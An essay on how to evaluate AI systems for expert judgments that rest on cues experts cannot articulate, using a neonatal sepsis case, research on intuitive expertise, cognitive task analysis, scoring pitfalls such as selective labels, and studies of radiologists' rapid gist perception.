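# Evaluating AI on Tasks Where Experts Rely on Cues They Cannot Put into Words

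## What experts notice but cannot say, and why it matters for testing AI

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that shows in what a person does but that the person cannot fully state. Cyclists have it, and so do many people whose judgments have serious consequences. A radiologist may sense that a scan is abnormal before finding the lesion, and a tax inspector may pick the right file without being able to say why. Developers now build AI systems for this kind of work, and evaluators usually test them by comparing their answers on a set of cases with a standard. That method works poorly when experts' success depends on cues that nobody has written down. A cue is any feature of a situation that a judge responds to, knowingly or not. Some expert hunches, however, are no better than guesses, and an AI system can ignore those without becoming less accurate.

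### A nurse and an infant

*The Power of Intuition* (Klein, 2004) describes two nurses on a night shift in an intensive care unit for newborns. Linda, an experienced nurse but new to neonatal care, was looking after a premature girl named Melissa, who was gaining weight and gave no particular cause for worry. Several times that night Linda found Melissa's temperature a little low, though always within the normal range, and each time she turned up the heat in the incubator. Melissa seemed sleepy at her feed. A technician had pricked her heel for a routine blood sample, and the spot was still bleeding slightly under its plaster.

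Near the end of the shift, Darlene, who had worked in the unit for six years and was mentoring Linda, walked past and thought the baby "just looked funny", as she put it later. She looked closer only after that, and saw mottled skin with a faint olive tinge, a slightly rounded belly and the bleeding heel. She examined the infant and found undigested food in the stomach, saw on the chart that the baby's temperature had been falling, asked Linda whether the baby had been lethargic, and called the duty physician. The physician immediately ordered antibiotics and a blood culture. The culture, which takes 24 hours, confirmed sepsis, an infection spreading through the bloodstream. Klein thinks that antibiotics would probably have come too late if they had been started only after that result.

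Clinicians call an impression like Darlene's clinical gestalt, an overall sense of a patient formed without a score or formula. Linda had noticed nearly every sign separately and had a harmless explanation for each. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) likewise describes signs of a bowel disease that mean little unless they occur together.

Klein chose this case because it is a good story. He advocates expert intuition, he tells the case already knowing its outcome, and he gives no count of the infants who looked funny to Darlene and turned out to be fine. The case makes it plausible that there was something to see, but no single case can show how often Darlene is right.

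### Polanyi's claim

The phrase usually used for such cases, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from *The Tacit Dimension* by Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. He set out the reasoning behind it in an earlier article, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), which distinguishes two ways of being aware of something. A person can attend to a thing, or rely on it while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on many small muscular adjustments. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the friend and relies on the set of the eyes and mouth. People can describe what they attend to, but they know what they merely rely on only through its contribution to the whole, so they describe it badly or not at all.

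One of Polanyi's main examples was medical diagnosis. A student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless until the student learns to apply it to patients. He also cited an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who showed subjects brief flashes of nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned.

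Polanyi adds that people can readily observe such particulars once somebody has identified them. "Cannot tell" therefore means that a person cannot name the cue at a certain time, and a researcher may later find it. He also held, more strongly, that even with a full list of the elements, a learner still has to discover the knack of putting them together, which no instruction can do for him.

An AI system that learns from labelled examples doesn't need anyone to state the rules, as a rule-based program does. Given enough photographs of infants' skin labelled with the later diagnoses, it might learn to detect the olive tinge without anyone having named it. Polanyi's argument therefore gives no reason to think that AI systems must fail at such tasks. It is a bigger problem for the people who build and test these systems, because they decide in advance what information the system will receive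 and what a good answer contains, and they mostly rely on what experts can tell them.

### What "cannot say" covers

Writers use "tacit knowledge" loosely. Gourlay found eight uses of the term, some of which cover things people know explicitly, and would reserve it for behaviour that depends on knowledge the actor is unaware of. When testing AI, it helps to separate three situations because each needs a different remedy.

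In one case, the expert does not know which cue they are responding to. Lazarus and McCleary's subjects were in this position, and Darlene may have been too. She could list mottled skin and a rounded belly afterwards, but she found those when she looked closer. She may have first stopped because of one of them, the infant's posture, or something else. Asking her cannot settle which it was, so an experimenter would have to change one feature at a time and see whether the judgment changes.

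In another case, the expert knows the cue but lacks the words for it. Darlene associated the olive tinge with infection, and Linda could see it once Darlene pointed it out, but "olive" on a chart would not help a reader who had never seen the colour. Darlene said that it is very hard to know the signs of sepsis "until you see them". Examples and photographs can convey a cue like this when a description cannot.

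Sometimes the expert could easily describe the cue, but nobody records it. Linda saw that the heel was still bleeding and could have written that down, but she had no reason to think it worth a note. A hospital can fix this by adding a field to a form, if it knows the field is worth having.

Collins (2001), a sociologist who studied how scientists pass on laboratory skills, classified unspoken knowledge in a similar way. Some of it goes unspoken because someone is holding back a trick or because it has to be shown in person, and it comes out as soon as people work side by side. Some becomes explicit only as the science advances and people learn what they had been doing all along. Some spreads through a community by contact but stays tacit, because nobody can put it into words.

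Test designers can also confuse these situations. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores on a "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting" test about making biological weapons. The questions are obscure to anyone outside the field, or have answers known only to people who have tried the protocol themselves. The expert consensus scored 80%. The test is multiple choice, so every answer is printed among the options, and it can measure only knowledge that someone can put into words. That knowledge may be what matters for judging whether a model could help a would-be attacker, but the test doesn't measure whether the model could recognise a failing culture by looking at it.

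### Where an evaluation can lose a cue

Suppose a hospital tests an AI system that warns of sepsis and uses Melissa's night as one of the test cases. The evaluation can omit the cue that mattered through its inputs, its scoring criteria, or its choice of cases and outcomes.

The recorded inputs are the information about a case that someone wrote down or a device captured, which an AI system can therefore receive. For Melissa, these included the monitors' readings, the temperatures and the feeding charts. Her colour, her belly and her heel were private information, meaning information an expert uses that is absent from the recorded inputs. Klein does not mention anyone charting them before Darlene stopped. Linda had turned up the heat four times, so without that extra heat Melissa's temperature would probably have fallen further than the chart shows. A system without the thermostat settings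 could not correct for this.

The inputs can also contain too much information. After Darlene rang the physician, Melissa's record showed an order for a blood culture in the early hours of the morning. A system that received this order could predict sepsis very well by relying on the nurse's judgment. A record of an expert's action that reveals their concern is an expert-behaviour signal. Such signals may be useful in practice, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the system could have warned Linda has to use only inputs from before Darlene walked past.

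Evaluators also have to choose whom to compare the system with. Comparing it with Darlene at the bedside shows which of them serves the infant better, but she has more information. A comparison with a nurse who reads only the chart is fairer, but few wards would ask which of those two does better.

Suppose the system writes a short assessment, and a grader marks it against a rubric, a list of written criteria. The rubric would probably have a point each for temperature, activity, feeding and colour. Linda could have earned most of those points, but she didn't sense that the signs belonged together or know that a falling temperature can be worrying even within the normal range.

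*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on this kind of loss in legal work. The researchers varied the prompt to make an AI model answer each of 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practising attorneys then judged the answers in two ways, by scoring them against expert-written rubrics and by saying which of two answers they preferred. The preferences matched the intended order with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For the rubric scores the correlation was 0.150, and scoring took more than twice as long. The difference is much smaller for individual judgments, where the better answer came out ahead 66.9% of the time by preference and 54.2% by rubric. The researchers also set the intended order themselves, although a lawyer with over 30 years' experience thought the differences realistic.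 Either tacit cues or poorly written rubrics could explain the result.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the same loss on a far larger scale. They gathered 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts, including accepted papers, merged code and upvoted jokes, and compared three models for predicting those judgments. The first used only checks that a program can run. The second added written criteria, which the researchers generated and refined at length. The third learned from the texts themselves. In all seven fields, the third model predicted people's preferences better than the written criteria did, with some of the largest gaps in peer review and creative writing. The researchers say they have ruled out a number of other explanations for the gap, but they do not claim that it is tacit knowledge. The gap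 also concerns people's preferences, whereas whether an infant has sepsis is a matter of fact. Still, the study is decent evidence that a system can learn from examples something that a determined effort to write criteria misses.

Rubrics still have advantages over a single overall score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, argues that an overall score comes without a reason, and that judges who give one tend to respond to features unrelated to quality. But according to *ExpertLongBench* (2025), instructors who publish a rubric for students often also grade with private criteria.

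The remaining place is the choice of cases and outcomes. To score a warning as right or wrong, an evaluator needs a reference standard, meaning an outcome or verdict to check it against. For sepsis, the blood culture is an obvious candidate. But Melissa had a culture that morning because Darlene was worried about her, and an infant who worries nobody may never have one. Researchers call this problem selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for the cases someone chose to investigate or treat. An evaluator might instead use a different outcome, such as whether the infant became critically ill, but that is worse in one respect. Melissa got antibiotics in time and lived, so she might count as a healthy infant, and a system that raised the alarm about her would be scored as giving a false alarm.

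Yang and colleagues point out that a strong legal brief can lose because the facts are bad, so who won is a poor guide to which brief was better. Test designers can avoid this difficulty by choosing only cases with clear answers, but doing so removes much of the expert judgment from the test. *Xpertbench* (2026) criticizes exam-style benchmarks for this and instead offers 1,346 tasks from practitioners' own work.

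### How experienced people decide

Much of what researchers know about people like Darlene comes from naturalistic decision-making, the study of how experienced people decide in real settings under time pressure and uncertainty. Klein, who helped found the field, interviewed commanders of firefighting crews with his colleagues in the 1980s. They expected to find the commanders comparing two options. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the commanders usually came up with only one option and needed no other. One fire chief told Klein that he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol, but then admitted that nobody had written the protocol down.

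Klein explains what they were doing with the recognition-primed decision model. The commander first recognizes the situation as a familiar type, which brings to mind the cues that matter, a sensible goal, an expectation of what will happen next and a usual course of action. If events do not match the expectation, the commander looks for more information and reassesses the situation. If they do match, the commander considers actions one at a time, without comparing them side by side, and starts by imagining the usual action in this particular building. If the action would work, the commander carries it out. If it would only partly work, the commander adjusts it, and if no adjustment would be enough, moves on to the next most plausible action.

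Darlene's case fits this account fairly well. She recognised a sick infant and knew from that what else to expect, so she checked the stomach, the chart and Linda's impression, and all three matched. Her usual action was to call the physician. Klein does not report what she imagined, but anyone who imagined waiting a day for a culture would see that the plan would fail.

A test that supplies a finished vignette (a written summary of a case used in place of the case itself) leaves out the middle of this process. Darlene collected half of her evidence herself. If someone else has already put the stomach contents, the temperature trend and the lethargy into one paragraph, most of the recognising is done, and a system can do well on the paragraph and still be no use on the ward.

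The evidence for the model is fairly good but has limits. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, published by ShadowBox Training, a firm with ties to Klein, reports that 117 of the 134 decision points in the firefighter research followed the pattern. Most of the exceptions came from one fire lasting several days in which the crews lacked relevant experience. The researchers worked from interviews and counted as a decision point any moment at which a novice could have acted differently. They classified decisions by how they were reached, so some of the 117 may have been wrong. In *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, Klein (2015) warns that experience does not automatically produce expertise. He describes an experiment in which experienced burglars and experienced police officers judged which houses were worth burgling. The burglars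 went by whether there was an alarm, and the police by easy access through ground-floor doors and windows. Both groups had years of practice, but the burglars presumably got faster feedback.

### When an intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman was a natural opponent for Klein because he had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment. The two worked together for several years expecting to disagree, but they mostly agreed. They start from Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as simply recognition, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to something stored in memory. Expert intuition therefore depends on two conditions. The environment has to contain regular cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person also has to have had an adequate chance to learn them, through long practice with quick,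 unambiguous feedback.

Neonatal nursing meets both conditions reasonably well. An infection changes an infant's body before it becomes obvious, so there are early signs to find. A nurse sees many infants and learns within a day or so whether an infant who worried her was ill.

Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's research, in which highly educated specialists did no better at long-range political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. History over such spans depends on too many accidents for the cues to be regular, and a forecaster who waits ten years for a result has little chance to learn from it. Much other work lies in between. For example, an officer who tries to spot liars at a border may never hear about those who got through.

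Feedback can also be quick and plentiful but misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and made his hunches come true. Anyone who scored him against recorded outcomes would have rated him an excellent diagnostician.

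People in the same profession can be expert at some tasks and poor at others. Nurses, physicians and auditors all appear both on a list of occupations where researchers had found real expertise and on a list where they had found poor performance. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well but be much less good at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. An evaluator therefore has to ask about the particular judgment, because agreement among experts is weak support until someone has shown that they are good at that task.

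Their firmest warning is that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training, and each time he felt that he knew the man and could predict how he would perform. He kept feeling this way even after the training school's figures showed that the predictions were almost worthless. Confidence tends to depend on how well the pieces of a story fit together, and they can fit well even when the evidence is weak. When expert verdicts are collected as a reference standard, giving more weight to the experts who feel surest may therefore add error.

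Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgment with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method was better in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and the humans were better in 8. They attribute much of this to consistency, since a formula uses weak cues the same way every time and people do not. But they also say a formula needs certain conditions to work, including the right variables, an outcome that one can measure reliably and a body of similar cases. A hospital that has lost the decisive cue from its inputs, outcomes or cases does not meet these requirements.

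Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions is real but emerges only under specifiable conditions. Those conditions are hard to check by reasoning alone, and Kahneman and Klein concede that nobody could have been sure of Tetlock's result beforehand. The conditions suggest where skill is likely, but confirming it requires measuring how often the experts are right.

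### Counting hits and false alarms

In a hypothetical example, four of ten infants on a ward have an infection. A nurse ranks all ten by how much they worry her, with 10 for the infant who worries her most.

| Nurse's concern | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

Suppose she calls the doctor for every infant at 7 or above. Sensitivity is the share of ill infants she catches, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of well infants she does not call about, here five of six, or 83%. If she calls at 4 or above instead, she catches all four ill infants, but her specificity drops to three of six, or 50%. Both figures changed because she moved her threshold, even though she knows no more about the infants than before, so neither figure means much without the other.

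The AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Four ill infants and six well ones make 24 pairs. The ill infants who scored 10 and 9 outrank all six well ones, the one who scored 7 outranks five, and the one who scored 4 outranks three. The ill infant therefore ranks higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.83.

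An alarm with a good AUC can still be wrong too often to use. If only 40 in 1,000 infants on a ward have an infection, a nurse or a system with 75% sensitivity and 83% specificity would catch 30 of them and raise about 160 false alarms.

All of these figures also depend on knowing who was ill. If the hospital in the ten-infant example took cultures only from the four who made the nurse call, and recorded the other six as healthy, the ill infant at 4 would be counted as healthy. The nurse's sensitivity would rise to 100%, her specificity to 86% and her AUC to 0.95, though her judgments had not changed. An AI system that correctly ranked that infant as the most likely to be ill would get a lower score for doing so. With sepsis, the error would probably be discovered within days, when the infant became visibly ill, but a false tax return that is never audited can stay recorded as honest indefinitely.

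## Interviews and observation: finding the cues experts use

An evaluator can count how often Darlene is right without knowing which cues she used, but must know the cues to tell whether an AI system's inputs contain them. Asking her may not reveal them, because nurses with her skill tend to credit experience or intuition without explaining further.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding the cues experts use. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, a report for engineers who design equipment, compares an ordinary task analysis to a recipe. A recipe lists the ingredients and steps, but not what the dish looks like when it is done or what to change if the fruit is less ripe than usual. Cognitive task analysts look for this missing knowledge by interviewing experts, watching them work, or inferring their cues from large numbers of small judgments.

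### Going over one incident four times

Klein and his colleagues used the critical decision method in their research on firefighters. The interviewer asks an expert to recall one event that called for skill, and the two go over it four times. Klein prefers events that are unusual but not completely new, because people do routine work largely without thinking and have little expertise to draw on in a completely new situation.

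If an interviewer sat down with Darlene, she would tell the story briefly on the first pass. On the second, they would build a timeline of the heel prick, the feed, each temperature reading, the moment she walked past, and the call to the physician. The timeline lets the interviewer check that the story is consistent. It also establishes what Darlene could have known at each moment, which matters because someone who knows that the culture came back positive can easily remember a sign as earlier or clearer than it was.

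The third pass takes most of the effort. At each decision point (stopping, examining the infant, phoning), the interviewer draws on a standard set of questions. These cover what Darlene was seeing and hearing, what her goals were, how she would have summed up the infant to a colleague just then, and what else she could have done. The interviewer can also ask whether she would have decided differently if a key feature had been different. Darlene might answer that she would have phoned even if the heel had stopped bleeding, which is a prediction about her own behaviour that an experimenter could test.

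On the last pass, she would describe what a novice would have missed or misread. Experts leave out things that seem obvious to them, and imagining someone who lacks their knowledge can help them notice these omissions. Linda was the novice in this case, and comparing the two nurses would show the interviewer that the skill lay partly in connecting the signs.

Klein allows 45 minutes to an hour for one incident. He finds that the method works badly for procedural tasks such as starting an engine, because nobody remembers particular occasions. It also works badly where people get no feedback, since they may never have become expert and they don't know how their incidents turned out.

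### What the neonatal nurses had noticed

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter published a study in 1993 that applied the method to neonatal intensive care. They studied 22 nurses with an average of 13 years' experience, according to *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, a later study of firefighters. The nurses could often tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed anything. Klein, citing an earlier report on this work, writes that the nurses could not explain how they knew until the interviewers took them through particular cases.

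In a 2008 review of cognitive task analysis, Clark, Feldon and colleagues put the number of cues at 70, including 25 that did not appear in the medical or training literature of the time. Some contradicted what a nurse would have learned from adult patients. Klein's *Sources of Power* (1998) gives irritability as an example. Adults with an infection tend to become more irritable, but premature infants become less so, and it is worrying when an infant who has cried at every weighing one day doesn't. The head of the unit asked Crandall to come back and teach the cues to her staff, the same nurses who had supplied them.

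So the nurses could describe much of what looked like intuition when asked in the right way. The study is much weaker evidence that the cues predict infection. The nurses supplied both the cues and the cases, and as with Darlene's story, there is no count of the infants who showed the same signs and were fine. The project's description on Grantome, a database of research grants, includes a plan to have experienced and novice nurses evaluate the resulting profile of nurses' decisions. That would show whether Crandall had understood how the nurses made decisions, but not whether their cues predict infection.

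In her study of the bowel disease necrotising enterocolitis, Militello first asked each nurse about a case where the nurse had correctly suspected the disease. As a useful precaution, she then asked for a case where the nurse's suspicion was wrong and one where the nurse had missed the early signs. She interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and 5 less experienced ones at three hospitals, for up to two hours each, and divided their roughly 31 incidents into 117 moments at which a nurse's view of the infant changed. Two raters independently coded a sample of these moments. Their agreement on which cues were present was 0.81 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the list of cues doesn't depend much on who reads the transcripts. Their agreement on the nurses' actions was only 0.50.

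Militello could then write down something close to a rule. One or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling belly or undigested food in the stomach, make an experienced nurse suspicious. If two or more appear together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, the nurse usually calls someone. If there is a late sign, such as a hard or discoloured belly, the nurse calls at once. A programmer could easily implement most of this, but one of the signs of infection on Militello's list is "look of the baby", which she had not been able to break down further in two hours of questioning.

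Her results give two reasons for caution to anyone building a test on such a list. First, she counted how often nurses mentioned each cue at each level of concern, but didn't compare how often it was present in correct and mistaken hunches, so she had no hit rate even though she had asked about mistakes. Second, she was surprised to find few differences between the two groups of nurses. She suggests that two years on the job may be enough to learn the strategies. But the groups may have learned to talk about the signs equally well and still differed in how early they could see them.

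Other researchers collect only successes. ShadowBox Training's *Guarding Against Fixation, Leaning on Stories* reports interviews with 43 emergency department practitioners about how they got challenging diagnoses right. The clinicians connected the symptoms through a story about what was happening to the patient in 63.3% of the cases, and worked through a list of possible diagnoses in only 30%. This is decent evidence about how these clinicians think, but we would also need to look at failures to know whether storytelling helps.

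### Worry with and without a reason

Many hospitals have a rapid response team that nurses can call when a patient on an ordinary ward gets worse. The usual trigger is a vital sign outside set limits, but some hospitals also let nurses call simply because they are worried. In *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) reviewed 18 studies of adult wards to find out what prompts that worry. They extracted 170 terms, merged them into 37 signs and symptoms, and sorted these under ten headings. Most of the headings are ordinary clinical signs, such as pain, agitation, and changes in breathing, circulation or mental state. The rest include the patient's own sense of being unwell, the nurse's impression that the patient doesn't look right, and "knowing without a rationale", which covers gut feelings and things a nurse "cannot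 put a finger on".

Many of the signs that nurses could describe are changes too small to set off an alarm, such as a breathing rate slightly above yesterday's or skin "just a bit paler". Another sign is that the patient needs more and more oxygen to keep the same blood level. As with Linda's incubator, the readings look steady only because a nurse keeps turning up the supply.

Knowing without a rationale came up in 11 of the 13 qualitative studies of how nurses recognise that a patient is getting worse, but in none of the five studies that analysed actual calls made out of worry. This may be because a nurse who phones a team in the middle of the night wants to offer a reason, and someone then has to write one down. Or perhaps nurses emphasise intuition more when a researcher asks about it. The review cannot settle which explanation is right. An evaluator could therefore conclude that nurses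 can always say why they are worried if they used only the call records, or that nurses often can't if they used only the qualitative studies.

Even when a nurse can't explain a worry, a ward can log its time and the patient it concerns, then compare it with what happens next. Developers can also look for traces of worry in the records, as the developers of the hospital warning system CONCERN did. Douw and colleagues wanted to know what prompts worry and did not try to measure its accuracy. They noted that it was still unclear whether letting nurses call for help because of worry alone improved patients' outcomes. They also kept all the qualitative studies in their review despite the studies' limitations.

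### Can experts report what moved them?

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave the classic reason to doubt people's explanations of their own judgments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining a judgment often report a plausible cause because they have no access to the actual one. Darlene might likewise name mottled skin because she knows it is a sign of sepsis, whether or not she relied on it.

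Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people are fairly good at reporting what they were attending to, and much worse at explaining why they did something. On this view, Darlene's account of what she was seeing and hearing is more reliable than her account of why she chose to phone. The shoppers were also not experts, and the stockings gave them nothing to be expert in. This reply seems right to me for the signs Darlene found when she bent over the incubator. It helps less with the glance that made her stop, because she was not attending to the infant until then.

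Asking people to describe what they saw can also make them worse at recognizing it. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a film of a bank robbery and had half of them describe the robber's face. Only 38% of those who described it then picked him out of a row of photographs, compared with 64% of the others. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. When several dozen laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014, the drop was about 16 percentage points if people wrote the description just before seeing the photographs, but only about 4 if they wrote it 20 minutes earlier. Researchers who want both to interview a nurse and to have her rate photographs of infants should therefore collect the ratings first.

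Experts also leave things out. Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation to open the airway through the neck, and compared what they taught with a full list of steps compiled from interviews with six surgeons. On average, the three omitted 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. Experts who write a rubric for grading an AI system's answers probably make similar omissions.

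The same study provides the best argument for careful interviewing, because the surgeons described 44% of the operation's steps unprompted and 66% with the interviewer's prompts. Klein has also found that general interviews produce idealised answers, and that some experts use them to expound their philosophy of the field. Questions about a particular night leave less room for that. But the full list of steps in the surgeons' study also came from interviews, so it omitted any step that none of the six surgeons could put into words. The percentages therefore only measure how much experts forget to mention.

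Watching people work avoids some of these problems. Klein describes a variant in which the researcher withholds information and notes what the expert asks for. In one study, researchers gave pilots a written account of a fault in an aircraft and inferred from their questions how each pilot understood it. An interviewer could do the same with a nurse and an infant's chart. The nurse's requests would show what she looks for, without her having to explain why. But the researcher has to build the scenario, and can't include a cue that nobody has thought of yet.

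### Inferring the steps from what tutors wrote

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to do without experts' explanations. They gave a language model examples of what expert maths tutors wrote to pupils and asked it to work out the steps in the tutors' thinking.

The examples came from a data set that Wang and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 700 excerpts from real tutoring conversations with children in the first to fifth grades. Each excerpt ends with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply, and expert tutors later wrote what they would have replied. In one, a child thinks that Mike, who had 4 cookies and ate 3, has 10 left. The novice praises the attempt and awards a point. The expert also praises it, but suggests drawing four cookies and erasing the ones Mike eats. Wang's team had also interviewed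 four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and condensed what they learned into three steps, each with a menu of options: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the excerpts to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and ending with encouragement. For comparison, the researchers had the model write one set of steps without seeing any excerpts, and another from the excerpts but limited to three steps, the same number as in the interview version.

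In the first study, GPT-4o replied to pupils' mistakes in 122 new excerpts, using one set of steps or none. GPT-4o also graded the replies from 0 to 10 on how useful, caring and human they sounded. With the eight steps inferred from the excerpts, its replies scored 0.72 points higher than with no guidance and 0.25 points higher than with the steps from the interviews. They also scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies. Either GPT-4o's replies were better than those of the experts it learned from, or its grading favoured qualities the experts weren't aiming for.

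For the second study, the researchers recruited human novices online, 100 for each of five groups, and excluded those who failed an attention check or ignored the instructions. The rest read their group's guidance, if any, and each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o graded the replies only on usefulness and caring, and the researchers calculated how far the novices fell short of the experts.

| Guidance the novices received | Novices | Average shortfall against experts (points) |
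|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| Model's steps, written without excerpts | 85 | 0.48 |
| Model's three steps, inferred from excerpts | 94 | 0.46 |
| Model's eight steps, inferred from excerpts | 91 | −0.09 |

The novices with the eight steps did about as well as the experts, and 0.52 points better than those with the interview steps, a difference well beyond chance. Nearly all of the advantage was in caring, where it was 0.82 points, and the two groups did not differ significantly in usefulness. Under the eight steps, the tutor begins by acknowledging the pupil's effort. About 60% of the replies from novices with these steps opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% in the group whose steps the model had written without excerpts.

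That is useful advice for a novice, but it's hardly something that experts know and cannot say. Cho and colleagues found evidence of this when they repeated the first study with general advice on correcting students that two American colleges had put online. The overall scores did not differ significantly from those for the eight steps. The college advice scored as well or better on caring, but the eight steps scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher on usefulness, which suggests that the model had learned something specific to teaching maths.

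The comparison with the interviews is also a little unfair, because Wang's three steps are a scheme for classifying a tutor's decisions, with up to eleven options at each step, while the model's eight steps read like instructions. When the model had to fit its steps into three, it lost its advantage over the interviews. Format can't be the whole explanation, because the instructions the model wrote without excerpts also did no better than the interviews. The model seems to have needed both the excerpts and the freedom to choose its own format.

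Eight experienced tutors checked the grading on a sample of 40 replies. Their ranking agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54), which presumably matters more for learning. Nobody measured whether pupils learned anything. The results were similar with two newer Anthropic models, but with an older and weaker one the interview steps did better.

The main limit in applying this to Melissa's case is that the tutoring task is entirely text. Everything the tutors responded to was in the excerpt, so the model could connect what they saw with what they did. A model with Darlene's charts and phone calls could learn when she tends to call, but if the olive skin is not in the records, the model could not infer it from her behaviour.

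### From interviews to a test specification

Klein lists five steps for turning interviews into requirements a designer can use. The analyst maps the task, finds the decision points, groups similar ones together, picks out the most important, and works out which cues and strategies experts use at each. For testing an AI system, it also helps to ask through which channel the expert gets each cue, whether anyone records it, and whether there is any evidence, apart from experts' accounts, that it predicts the outcome.

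For sepsis, some of that evidence exists. The Young Infants Clinical Signs Study Group (2008) examined nearly 9,000 sick infants under two months old whose families had brought them to clinics in six countries. Seven signs, including difficulty feeding, moving only when stimulated, and a temperature below 35.5°C, worked well for identifying the severely ill infants. The study did not cover premature infants in intensive care, so its results may not fully apply to them. The table applies the questions to four cues from Melissa's night.

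| Cue | Channel | Recorded? | Evidence that it predicts sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mottled skin with an olive tinge | Sight | No | Nurses' accounts only; Militello lists colour change for a related disease |
| Temperature drifting down within the normal range | Timing | Readings yes, incubator settings perhaps not | The Young Infants group tested a low cut-off, not a slow drift |
| Sleepy at her feed | Sight and touch | Feed yes, sleepiness only if a nurse notes it | The Young Infants group found that poor feeding and little movement predict severe illness |
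| Heel still bleeding after a blood test | Sight and timing | No | One case, told afterwards |

Cues that depend on timing need special care, because a record can contain them but make them hard to see. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner after several of them had announced that it was descending, when it was actually climbing. Klein points out that the ship's computers had the altitude but displayed it as a four-digit number on a crowded side screen, where by some estimates it took five to ten seconds to see a trend. An AI system that receives only Melissa's latest temperature has a similar problem, because a single reading can't show a trend. The specification should therefore require the whole series of readings, along with the incubator settings.

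It also matters who decides which cues go into the table. In work listed by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Saravanan, Jones and colleagues designed training in recognising sepsis by combining critical decision interviews with a Delphi study, which seeks consensus among a panel of experts. Consensus is a sensible way to decide what to teach students, but it is riskier for designing a test, because a panel may drop a cue that only a few nurses have noticed, and those are the cues most likely to be missing from the records as well.

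When a cell in the table is empty, the evaluator can arrange to collect the missing data or narrow the claim. If nobody records skin colour, the hospital can photograph the infants under constant light, or the evaluator can leave skin colour out and claim only that the system reads a chart as well as a nurse does. If nobody knows whether a slow-healing heel is a sign of illness, nurses can check the heel at fixed times in every infant who has had a blood test, and write down what they see before anyone knows which infants are ill.

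## Laboratory experiments: isolating cues that experts cannot report

Interviews reveal little about a glance like the one that made Darlene stop, but experimenters can study such glances under controlled conditions. They show an expert a case for a moment, ask for a verdict, then change one feature and ask again. The expert never has to explain the verdict. Psychologists have done this most thoroughly with radiologists, some of whom say that a scan can look bad before they have found anything wrong with it. Researchers use the term "gist signal" for the information that lets a radiologist tell abnormal images from normal ones better than chance after a glimpse of about half a second.

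### Half a second with a mammogram

In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed experienced radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second. According to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, the radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities. Most later experiments use mammograms (breast X-rays). A cross appears on the screen to fix the reader's gaze, and then a mammogram replaces it for half a second, long enough for perhaps two deliberate eye movements. A white outline of the breast then covers the image to stop the reader processing it further. The reader rates the image with no time limit, usually from 0 (clearly normal) to 100 (clearly abnormal).

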